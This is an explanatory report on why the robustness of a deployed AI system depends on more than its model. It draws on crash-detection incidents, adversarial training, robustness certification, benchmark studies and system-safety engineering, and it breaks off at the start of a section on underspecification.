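# Global robustness: why the robustness of an AI system depends on more than its model

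## What robustness means for a model and for a deployed system

Robustness, in machine learning, is the ability of a model or system to keep behaving acceptably when conditions change. Developers train a machine-learning model by adjusting it until its outputs match the known answers in a set of examples, then test it on examples they held back. Researchers have mostly studied the robustness of the model alone. But people use the model as part of a phone, a car or a hospital's software, where its output passes through other programs and other people before it has any effect, so the system can fail even when the model is sound.

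Automatic crash detection on phones is an everyday example. Apple (2022) trained the feature on more than a million hours of driving and crash records, and The Colorado Sun quotes its statement that it validated the sensors and algorithms on real and simulated crashes. If the readings match a severe crash and the owner does not cancel within 20 seconds, the phone calls the emergency services and plays a recording with its coordinates. In November 2025 a driver in San Antonio, Texas, went through a guardrail into a creek, and her phone made this call. KSAT's *SAPD briefly searched for a woman after getting an alert* (2026) reports that the call taker talked over parts of the recording, a dispatcher sent officers to a nearby street address, and the officers left after searching for less than 15 minutes. Thirty-seven hours later her family followed the phone's coordinates, which had a stated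 margin of two metres, and found her car and her body.

### Where the system ends

The model in this case is the classifier that decides from sensor readings whether a crash has happened. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) uses "model" for the learned artefact that holds the decision logic. This report uses the word in the same narrow sense, for the trained network or predictor alone, without the software and people around it. A component is any one part of a system, such as the model, the accelerometer, the countdown alarm or the recorded message. The deployed system is the model together with everything it runs with in use: data feeds, software, hardware, settings, safeguards and operators.

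Before judging robustness, an assessor has to draw a system boundary, the line between what is under assessment and its surroundings. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) splits every application into a system, the task it performs and the environment in which it performs it. If the system is only the phone, the San Antonio call was a success in a difficult environment, but if it also includes the emergency call centre and the police patrol, the system failed even though its model was right.

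The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a fairly broad definition of an AI system, which *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) gives as an engineered system featuring AI. But the survey, which covers more than 400 papers, found that researchers mostly assess robustness at the level of the model.

### Training, testing and distribution shift

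Developers usually split their data at random into three parts. They fit the model to the training data and use the validation data to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as how large a step the training algorithm takes. They keep the test data aside until the end, so the model's error on it is an estimate of its error on new cases. As Freiesleben and Grote (2023) explain in *Beyond generalization*, this estimate assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions.

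Skiers do not fit that assumption. The Colorado Sun reported that on one weekend in December 2022, dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, took 71 automatic crash calls from phones and watches at four ski areas, and none involved an emergency. A fall on a slope can jolt a phone much as a car crash does, and Apple's training records came from cars. A difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

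The shift also undermined the safeguard. Apple had given owners those 20 seconds to cancel a mistaken call, but skiers in thick clothing sometimes missed the alarm, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Yet Another Report About iPhone 14's Crash Detection Feature* (2023), and phones deep in pockets went unanswered when dispatchers called back. Apple issued software updates in 2022 to reduce false calls. Summit County still counted 185 false calls between 13 and 22 January 2023, though many owners may not have installed the updates by then.

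A held-out test on driving data could not have exposed either problem. Zhang and colleagues explain that such tests miss problems because test data usually don't fully represent future data, and because tests on stored data leave out problems that arise in live use, such as lost data and delayed calls. Freiesleben and Grote collect cases from other fields. One model matched certified ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease during development, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light. Some shifts are deliberate, as when researchers placed a coloured patch in a scene and disabled the motion-sensing part of a self-driving car's vision. Others result from using the model, as when people learn how a loan model scores them and change their behaviour to suit it.

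Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, conclude that a good held-out score is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A model that cannot handle familiar cases will almost certainly do badly on unfamiliar ones. A good score is not sufficient because the training set is finite and the way people collect it favours some cases, while the variety of real inputs has no practical limit. Engineers call the resulting gap between development and use train-serving skew.

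### The four parts of a robustness claim

Nobody can check the bare claim that something is robust. Freiesleben and Grote argue that a checkable claim has to fill in four places: the target, which must stay stable; the modifier, which may change; the domain, which fixes the range of changes; and the tolerance, which fixes how far the target may move. In their notation, simplified a little, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α if

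d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures the distance between the normal target and the target after the change. The notation do(M = m) comes from the study of causation and means that someone sets M to the value m while leaving the target's other causes alone. For example, a diagnostic model may score equally well at two hospitals with different scanners because an easier mix of patients at one hospital hides a loss caused by its scanner. The robustness claim concerns what would happen if only the scanner changed.

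Ben Braiek and Khomh adapt this scheme to the model by fixing two of its four parts. The target is always predictive performance and the modifier is always the input data, so an assessor chooses only the range and the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote leave all four open and allow any stage of development or use to be the target or the modifier, as long as the modifier comes before the target. ISO defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, that phrase sets no limit on the range, so no finite set of tests could support a claim of robustness.

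The table fills in the four places for a self-driving vehicle and for Freiesleben and Grote's running example, a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | X-ray classifier | Whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay stable | Share of images it labels correctly | Collision rate, and share of trips it completes |
| What may change | The machine that took the image | Weather, traffic, road works, destination, state of the sensors, software version |
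| Over what range | Five named X-ray machines | City streets below 60 km/h, no snow, at most one sensor out of action |
| Within what tolerance | A loss of at most 2 percentage points | No rise in collisions; one trip in ten may end early with a safe stop |

The range in the vehicle's column is close to what engineers call an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is supposed to work. The last row of that column relies on a fallback, which is what a system does when it is unsure or a part fails, such as stopping or asking a person. The classifier's column has no fallback because a bare classifier can only return a label.

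A vehicle also has several targets at once, and these can conflict. Jensen and colleagues describe a car that drives the same way whatever the light, temperature or road surface, which may keep its delivery times steady but leaves its safety fragile. Another car slows down when snow or leaves hide the road, which keeps its safety steady but makes its delivery times less predictable. They add that harder conditions would lower the performance of even a theoretically optimal system, so robustness is a matter of degree and makes most sense as a comparison between systems.

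Tolerance for errors also depends on who has to deal with them. Apple's stated aim for crash detection was to catch as many severe crashes as possible while keeping false alarms low. Salaz reports in *Rist Canyon Volunteer Fire Department Warns of False Automated 911 Alerts* that volunteer firefighters in another part of Colorado receive about five false alarms for every real emergency. The typical cause is a phone left on the roof of a car. The department still credits automatic calls with speeding its response to a rollover. The same kind of error was much harder to tolerate in Summit County, where the head of the call centre said that crash notifications took up her whole day.

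Moving from the model's error rate to the system's also changes the units, here from misses per obstacle to misses per hour of driving. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other organisations, gives the example of an obstacle detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand. A car in a city may meet an obstacle every minute, which gives 0.06 misses per hour. On a country road with one obstacle an hour, the figure is 0.001. The same model therefore misses sixty times as many obstacles per hour in the city as on the country road. These figures don't account for misses that the rest of the car would catch.

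### Local and global robustness of a network

For neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, researchers have turned the four-part claim into mathematics that a computer can check. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, give the two standard definitions. Local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one input. A classifier N is ε-robust at an input x if

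for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, N assigns x′ the same class as x.

The bars measure the distance between two inputs, often as the largest change to any single pixel or reading. If x is a photograph of a stop sign, the property guarantees that changing each pixel by up to ε will not change the label on that photograph, but it guarantees nothing about other photographs.

Global robustness of a network removes the reference input. Let Ω be the set of all allowed inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for each reading. For a chosen output of the network, N is (ε, δ)-globally robust if

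for every x and x′ in Ω, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ.

Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead and should never respond to two nearly equal situations with drastically different control actions, anywhere in its operating range. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy network that satisfies a bound of this kind. It takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs the first input plus the larger of the two. Moving each input by at most 0.05 changes each of those terms by at most 0.05, so the output never changes by more than 0.1, whatever the starting point. The network is therefore (0.05, 0.1)-globally robust.

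To verify a real network, a tool has to follow two runs at once and track, layer by layer, how far apart they can drift. Tracking this exactly takes a lot of computation, so most tools compute a range that certainly contains the true difference but may be wider. If that range stays within δ, the property holds. If it does not, the property may still hold, so Fukuda and colleagues split the problem into cases until the ranges are tight enough. Tools for local robustness handle networks with thousands of neurons. The previous leading tool for the version of global robustness that Athavale and colleagues study handled about 15 neurons. Their own tool handles layers 500 neurons wide, which is enough for small networks that CERN uses to sort particle data and that wearable devices use to recognise activities.

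No useful classifier can be locally robust at every point, because nearly identical inputs on either side of the boundary between two labels get different labels. One remedy that Wang and colleagues describe is to let the network decline to answer near the boundary. Athavale and colleagues instead require two similar inputs to receive the same label only when the network is highly confident about both. They justify ignoring the remaining cases partly because low-confidence predictions may go to a person for inspection. This definition is sensible, but it makes the practical value of a proof about the network depend on whether someone does inspect those predictions.

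### Global robustness of a whole system

Wang and colleagues found no agreed definition of global robustness, and the term has a second, much wider sense. Delseny and colleagues use it for a system's response to several deviations in its "inputs" at once. They count as an input any factor that contributes to the system's behaviour, including data, design choices and internal settings. They point out that a change in architecture or hyperparameters, or a slight change in the computed weights when engineers install the network on its final hardware, can make the system behave worse. Zhang and colleagues similarly measure robustness as the drop in correctness after a disturbance to any component of a machine-learning system, including the training program and the underlying software library.

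In this report, global robustness means that the whole deployed system behaves acceptably under combined changes in its inputs, settings, components and surroundings, except where the text refers to the global robustness of a network. A proof of a network's global robustness covers every input in Ω and assumes that everything else stays fixed. It does not cover a failed sensor that sends readings outside Ω, a software update that changes the units of a reading, or both together.

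Delseny and colleagues reserve the word robustness for the machine-learning component and call the system's contribution resilience. They represent the relation as nested zones. In the innermost zone, conditions are nominal and the component delivers the expected service. Around it is an extended zone where conditions are abnormal but the component still works, and the width of this zone is the component's robustness. Further out, the component fails, but mechanisms elsewhere in the system prevent a general failure. Beyond that, the system fails. For example, a car's pedestrian detector might work as specified in daylight and still work in drizzle. Low sun might make it fail, in which case a monitor detects the degraded image and slows the car. In thick fog at speed, the monitor's warning might come too late to prevent a system failure.

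The zones show that a system can be acceptable in conditions where its model is not, so a model's limits are not necessarily the system's limits. But the drawing is based on the assumption that problems begin when conditions exceed what a component can handle. In San Antonio, the system as a whole failed while the model was in its innermost zone, detecting a real car crash of the kind it was built to detect. The drawing also leaves out interaction failures, in which every component meets its specification but the combination still goes wrong.

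People disagree about where robustness belongs. Some place it mainly in the model, because a better model removes most failures at their source. Others place it in the engineered system, whose monitors, spare parts and fallbacks determine whether an error becomes an accident. A third group holds that no engineered system is robust apart from the people who run it and the surroundings it works in, which it may itself change. They also disagree about whether tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole, whether a more capable model makes a more robust system, whether anyone can foresee and test real operating conditions in advance, and what evidence would show that a deployed system is robust. Any auditing requirement depends on that last question.

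## The view that robustness belongs mainly to the model

People who place robustness mainly in the model point out that the model makes the decisions. When a phone's crash classifier mistakes a fall on a ski slope for a car crash, the countdown, the recording and the emergency call all work as designed but produce a false alarm. A classifier that could tell the two apart would have prevented it. *AI as systems not just models*, an essay that argues for a wider view, still compares the model to a car's engine.

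The way companies buy models strengthens this case. A small firm that builds a document scanner on another company's model can test its own product, but it usually can't retrain the model or look at its training data. If the model misreads faded print, so does every product that uses it. The supplier can fix the fault once for all of them, while each product maker would have to find it and write a workaround.

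Some engineers also have fewer places to put a workaround. Older driving software used separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, so engineers could insert a check between any two of them. Some developers now train a single network to go from camera images to steering, so more of the car's robustness has to come from training.

### Training against the worst case

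The best-known way to make a model itself more robust is adversarial training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that the model gets it wrong, such as a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its average loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead minimised the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

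min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, for example any change of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel.

Training alternates between the "max" and the "min". For the "max", the training program attacks the current network. It starts with a random permitted change to the picture, then works out whether slightly increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone past its limit, and repeats. This attack is called projected gradient descent. For the "min", the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.

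If the attack always found the worst permitted change, a low enough loss would prove that no permitted change could fool the network on those inputs. But the attack is a search and might miss that change. To check this, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of five pictures from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses for each picture clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack of the same general type would do much better. Under their strongest attacks, their best network for handwritten digits kept 89% accuracy, and their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46%. They concluded that secure networks were "within reach".

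Progress since then has been real but slow. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) studies a faster form of adversarial training that attacks each picture with a single step. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the simplest version produced a network that labelled 84.89% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but 0.00% of attacked ones, because it had learned to withstand only the one-step attack. The paper's improved method scored 79.81% on ordinary pictures and 51.31% under a 50-step attack. Under AutoAttack, a suite that combines several attacks, the same network scored 42.43%. Any such score is therefore an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack can only lower it.

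By 2023 the best networks on a public leaderboard had reached about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, using 50 million synthetic training images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still treats adversarial examples as an unsolved problem.

### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Snow or a different make of scanner can alter an image far more than small pixel changes do, and nobody can write down the set S for "a hospital the model has never seen". For these cases researchers use benchmarks whose test data differs from the training data in some known way. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions to photographs. WILDS gathers ten real-world datasets, including satellite images and tissue slides.

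Early results were discouraging for researchers who hoped to make models robust through special training methods. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark called DomainBed tested 14 training methods in the same way on seven image datasets, and most of the gains reported in earlier papers turned out to come from inconsistent testing.

Plain accuracy turned out to be a better guide. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many different models on the same data, then tested them on held-out data from the same source and on data from another source. When they plotted one score against the other, the points usually fell close to a straight line, across more than 3,000 models and several pairs of datasets. For CIFAR-10 and a second test set collected in nearly the same way, the line accounted for 99.7% of the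 variation among 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4% among 162 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

The line is straight only after the axes are rescaled with the probit transform, which gives a rise from 50% to 84% as much room as a rise from 84% to 97.7%. Models still lost accuracy on the shifted data, often a good deal. But the loss was predictable, and a developer who improved a model on familiar data could expect it to improve on unfamiliar data too. This supported the model view, at least for the model's own scores. It did not show whether robustness follows task performance in a whole system.

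Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions to the pattern. Among models that detect breast cancer in tissue slides, those that scored 95% at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a hospital with different staining and imaging. Adding random noise to every pixel also weakened the pattern.

Work since 2025 has cast doubt on the line. Models can learn spurious correlations, or shortcuts, which are features that happen to go with the right answer in the training data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow. If cows also stand on grass in the "shifted" test data, the shortcut raises the score on both the original and the shifted data, and the model looks robust. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line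 Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out the conditions under which a shift would expose a shortcut, and proved that the line disappears under those conditions. They then audited the leading benchmarks and found that most still produce the line. On this reading, a neat line is a sign that the benchmark leaves out the shifts that matter most.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the hidden failures in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the models' accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the new collection. The researchers then used a program to search for a subset of the test images with the lowest possible correlation.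 On a subset of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on those images.

Both figures can be true at once. Suppose a better model loses 3 percentage points on those 77% of images and gains 20 points on the other 23%. Its overall score goes up by about 2 points, so the loss doesn't show on the line.

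A search for subsets that reverse the correlation will usually find some, so the controls matter. Subsets chosen at random kept the positive correlation, and the hardest images gave a correlation near zero, so the program was not merely collecting difficult cases. The researchers also used different models for the search and the final test. The size of the effect varies by dataset. In PACS, a benchmark of drawings and photographs, only about 6% of the test images reversed the pattern. The preprint called the line "often an artifact" of averaging, but the published abstract says only that it "can be" one.

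Newer models also lose accuracy on shifted data. *OODBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o answered 86.72% of questions correctly on familiar kinds of image, but 74.94% and 58.92% on two shifted sets. Such losses are hard to predict when shortcuts are involved. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for estimating a model's accuracy on shifted data failed on datasets where an irrelevant attribute was strongly linked to the label.

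Supporters of the model view can reply that all this calls for better measures of the model. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers one, which is how well the steps in a model's answers match what is in the images. Of two models with accuracies within one percentage point of each other, the one with better-matched steps lost 4–7% less on shifted data. The evidence is thin, with eight models on three benchmarks, but it suggests that measurable properties besides accuracy help predict a model's robustness. MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* also points out that a hospital that finds a subset of data on which a model does poorly can use it to improve the model for its own patients.

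### Certifying a bound over every input

Benchmarks test only a sample of the inputs a model might receive. Certification aims to prove that a property, such as a network's global robustness, holds for every input within a stated range.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, explain the difficulty with a tiny network. It has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and three neurons:

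h₁ = max(0, a + 0.5b), h₂ = max(0, b − 0.5a), output = max(0, h₁ − h₂).

If each input moves by at most 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.2. For a network this small, a computer can find this exact bound by checking every combination of active and inactive neurons. The number of combinations doubles with each extra neuron, so most tools approximate the bound.

A crude method works out that each hidden neuron ranges from 0 to 1.5 and concludes that the output lies between 0 and 1.5 both before and after the change. This limits the change in output to 1.5, which is correct but 7.5 times too large. The researchers' method tracks the gap between the two runs at every neuron. Each hidden neuron can move by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the output can move by at most 0.3, a limit that is 1.5 times too large.

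Exact methods could not finish analysing a 64-neuron network in a day, but this approach certified networks with more than 5,000 neurons in under five hours. For the largest networks, the certified limit was almost three times the biggest change the researchers could produce by attacking them, so the true limit lies somewhere between the two.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call efforts to certify robustness "necessarily futile". They train a classifier on five numbers. It labels all five correctly, but its boundary is at about 0.695, so lowering the training example 0.7 by 0.01 changes its label. Every useful classifier has this problem at its boundaries, but the objection applies much less to networks that output a quantity, such as a distance, because a quantity can change gradually.

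In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) accept that a fully robust classifier is not realistically obtainable for many applications, and instead estimate how often a classifier fails. They use a program to generate a large random sample of realistic inputs of each class, then check whether the classifier is robust in the neighbourhood of each input. This gives a failure rate that is accurate to within a chosen margin with a chosen probability. With the simplest way of sampling, halving the margin takes about four times as many samples. The result holds only for inputs like those the program generates, so someone has to judge whether they resemble real inputs.

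### From a bound on the network to a bound on the vehicle

A limit on a network's error can sometimes be turned into a limit on what a whole machine does. Suppose a delivery robot has to follow the centre line of a corridor. Let x(t) be its distance from the line in metres at step t, with positive numbers to the right. A network estimates this distance from a camera image with some error e(t), and at each step the controller corrects half of what it measures:

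x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5(x(t) + e(t)) = 0.5x(t) − 0.5e(t).

If a certificate guarantees that the error is at most 0.2 metres in either direction, the new distance is at most half the old one plus 0.1. A robot that starts one metre off the line is at most 0.6 metres away after one step, then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. This bound keeps shrinking towards 0.2, because half of 0.2 plus 0.1 is 0.2 again, so the long-run deviation cannot exceed 0.2 metres. A smaller bound could fail, because if the robot is 0.2 metres to the right and the error stays at −0.2, the controller measures zero and leaves the robot where it is.

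Nobody had to test the robot in every corridor to reach this result. This is the most persuasive argument for the model view, because a property of the network, together with a few lines of algebra, settles how the whole machine behaves. But the algebra needs several assumptions:

- The certificate has to limit the error itself. Global robustness of a network limits only how much the output changes when the input changes. A network that reports a distance of one metre for every image never changes its output at all, and it is useless.
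- The camera has to deliver images within the certified range, which mud on the lens might prevent.
- The wheels have to carry out each correction in full, and the controller has to act on a fresh measurement, since a delay changes the equation.
- Nothing else may move the robot. If a sloping floor pushes it by up to 0.05 metres per step, the long-run limit rises from 0.2 to 0.3.
- The robot has to run the same network that the tool checked, including the same rounding of its weights.

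Wang, Huang and Zhu applied a fuller version of this argument to adaptive cruise control in a simulator. A car follows another car whose speed varies at random. A five-layer network, trained on 100,000 images, estimates the distance to the car in front from a small camera image. A controller uses that estimate and the car's own speed to set the acceleration ten times a second. The researchers called the car safe if its distance to the car in front stayed between 0.5 and 1.9 and its speed between 0.1 and 0.7, in the simulator's units.

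They used the equations of motion and the limits on the other car's speed to calculate a set of safe states that the car would never leave as long as the distance estimate was wrong by no more than 0.14. The largest error on their unaltered images was 0.0730, and their certificate proved that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 could move the estimate by at most another 0.0568. These add up to 0.1298, which is under 0.14, so the car is safe.

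Of that total, 0.0568 is a proven bound for every image in the stated range, while 0.0730 is only the worst case in a dataset. If a new image produced an error above 0.0832, about 14% more than the worst measured, the total would exceed 0.14 and the proof would no longer apply. The researchers also assumed that the car measures its own speed perfectly, and estimated the inaccuracy of their equations of motion from simulations.

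They then attacked the camera images during more than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, the error never passed 0.14 and the car stayed safe. At 5/255 the error sometimes passed 0.14, but no unsafe state followed, so the calculation had some margin. At 10/255 about 17% of the simulations became unsafe. The guarantee was sound, but it applied to a fairly narrow range of disturbances. Someone still has to show that a real camera stays within that range.

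### Which repairs belong in the model

Most of the assumptions in the robot example concern things outside the network, and retraining cannot make them true. The same point is central to a dispute about AI safety. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write mainly about misuse. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any other message about a deadline, and the harmful part is on the linked page, which the model never receives. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that defences should mostly be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

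They also suggest why the model view is appealing. If safety belonged to the model, a company could test a model, declare it safe and release it, and everyone would know whom to hold liable if the guarantee failed. This is a fair warning about motives, but it isn't evidence about where failures come from.

O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, answered them in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He agreed with many of their points but objected to ruling out either kind of repair in advance. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model, while others belong in the system around it or in the way people deploy it. Choosing between them takes skill and careful thought.

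The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so training a model to refuse to produce it is important. They also expect their argument to apply less strongly to accidents and adversarial inputs, which are the failures closest to robustness. Their essay is therefore a weaker objection to the view that robustness belongs mainly to the model than to the same view about misuse.

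To judge whether retraining could fix a failure, it helps to ask whether the input contains the information needed to get the answer right. If a pathologist can read a slide from a new hospital and the model can't, the slide contains the information, and more varied training data may fix the problem. The same may be true of a ski fall mistaken for a car crash, if the two produce different enough patterns of jolts. But retraining won't help a skier hear an alarm through thick clothing.

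For some requests, the missing information is about the person asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes that the same question can be harmless from one user and dangerous from another. A model that judges only the text has to guess which user it has, and a dishonest user can write a reassuring story into the request. The paper proposes verifying users, for example by checking which institution they belong to, and using the result to help decide whether to let the model answer.

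*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) describes three layers for limiting what a model will do: the data developers train it on, changes to its weights or internal representations, and guardrails that check its inputs, outputs and actions in use. Each layer tends to fail in its own ways when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. A supplier can filter data and adjust weights once for all its customers. But guardrails on actions depend on what each product allows the model to do, so the product's maker has to do much of the work on them.

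## The view that robustness belongs to the engineered system

Sound parts do not always work well together, and improving the model won't repair a fault in how a product uses it. People who think robustness belongs to the engineered system therefore focus mainly on how its parts control and affect one another. The approach goes back to aerospace engineers in the 1950s. Its best-known recent advocate is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had become discouraged that careful safety analyses seemed to have little effect on accidents.

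### Accidents without a broken part

In 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed during its descent. Investigators attributed the loss to false signals from the landing legs as they unfolded. The software engineers had instructions to treat such signals as touchdown, so their program switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, points out that neither the legs nor the software had failed. The false signals were normal and expected, and the software met its requirements. More reliable legs or software would not have saved the craft, because the designers had not worked out how unfolding the legs would affect the engine program. She calls this a component interaction accident, a kind of failure that the nested zones of Delseny and colleagues leave out.

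Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often treat as the same property. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. A stronger pressure tank will burst less often, but at a higher pressure, so the explosion may do more damage. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on products that use machine learning, extends the tank example with a valve that releases gas when the pressure climbs. With the valve, even a tank with thinner walls can be the safer choice.

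The chapter applies the same distinction to models. It classes a model's accuracy and robustness as forms of reliability, and advises developers to treat every model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the product to cope with its mistakes. This is good advice, but it doesn't cover everything people want from a robust system. They also want the system to do its job, and a delivery robot that never leaves its garage avoids accidents without making any deliveries.

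The claim that no part was broken also depends on having a specification. The lander's software had one, so Leveson could show that it had not failed. A crash classifier has no written rule for what counts as a crash, only examples. When it mistakes a skier's fall for a car crash, one person can call the classifier broken and another can call it a sound component in the wrong place. Part of the dispute between the model view and the system view is about which description to use.

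### Leveson's hazard analysis

Leveson explains accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a program or a person, gives commands, receives feedback and acts on its current picture of the situation. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from a hazard and a diagram showing what each controller commands. She developed it because widely used older techniques did not handle design errors or accidents in which every part works as specified.

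In the first step, an analyst asks whether each command could be unsafe in any of four ways. Leveson's simplest example is a high-power source behind a door, with a controller that should cut the power when the door opens and restore it when the door closes. The table lists her answers beside an illustrative set for a car's automatic emergency brakes.

| How a command can be unsafe | Power source behind a door | Automatic emergency braking |
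|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | Power stays on when the door opens | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | Power comes on while the door is open | The car brakes hard on an empty road with a lorry close behind |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The controller waits too long to cut the power, or restores it before the door has fully closed | The car brakes too late to stop in time |
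| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because each command is a single switch | The brakes release before the car has stopped |

The first two rows roughly correspond to a detector's missed detections and false alarms, which a held-out test measures. The last two rows are about timing, which a test on stored images usually doesn't measure. Each row becomes a requirement. For example, the power must go off within a set number of milliseconds after the door opens.

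In the second step, the analyst works around the control loop and asks how each unsafe command could arise. This can expose gaps in the requirements. Leveson notes that requiring the power to be off "when the door is open" would be wrong, because the controller may not know the door's position. The power has to be off whenever the door is not closed. A classifier that can answer only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" has the same gap if the rest of the car treats "no pedestrian" as a clear road. The analyst also asks how the safeguards might weaken over the years, and plans audits to catch this.

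Engineers have used the method to look for ways that an interceptor in the US missile defence system might launch by accident. The real details are secret, so Leveson published a fictional version. In it, a command that enables firing too early could make an accidental launch possible, while a late command only delays a launch, which is not the hazard under study.

How well the method works depends on the people who use it. Leveson reports that it has proved cheaper and more effective than older techniques, but she invented it. According to the textbook chapter, no hazard analysis can be guaranteed to find every hazard.

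### Why changing one input changes everything

Engineers at Google made a similar argument about machine learning in 2015. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, describes the maintenance work that builds up around a model after a team puts it into use. Technical debt is a programmer's term for the extra work that a quick solution creates later. The paper's best-known principle is "changing anything changes everything".

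Suppose a model estimates a room's temperature from two equally noisy thermometers, A and B. Training gives each a weight of 0.5. An engineer then replaces A with a better thermometer whose errors have one ninth of the variance, and retrains the model. The best weights are now 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so B's influence has fallen by four fifths even though B itself has not changed. A fault that makes A read ten degrees too high used to shift the estimate by five degrees and now shifts it by nine. The new system is more accurate in normal operation but more fragile when A fails. Sculley and colleagues extended this point about inputs to hyperparameters, the choice of training data and almost every other adjustment a team might make.

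They also warned about undeclared users. Suppose a team stores its model's delivery-time estimates in a shared table, and another department starts using them to decide how many drivers to hire. When the team corrects the model's overestimates, the department ends up short of drivers. The model is more accurate, but the team doesn't know that anyone else depended on the old errors.

Settings are a third source of trouble. They determine which inputs a model uses, how a program prepares its data and where the thresholds lie. In a mature system, lines of settings can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, yet teams often review and test them much less carefully. A related danger is that a setting can switch old experimental code back on. The paper cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of such code.

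The 2015 paper reports experience without measurements and predates today's language models, but later incidents fit it well. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company whose scheduled job changed the model that indexed its documents but not the one that encoded users' questions. Nobody noticed the resulting poor answers for nine days.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

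In 2020 D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, most of them also at Google, raised a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that have the same held-out score but behave differently in use. A developer then cannot use the score to choose between them.

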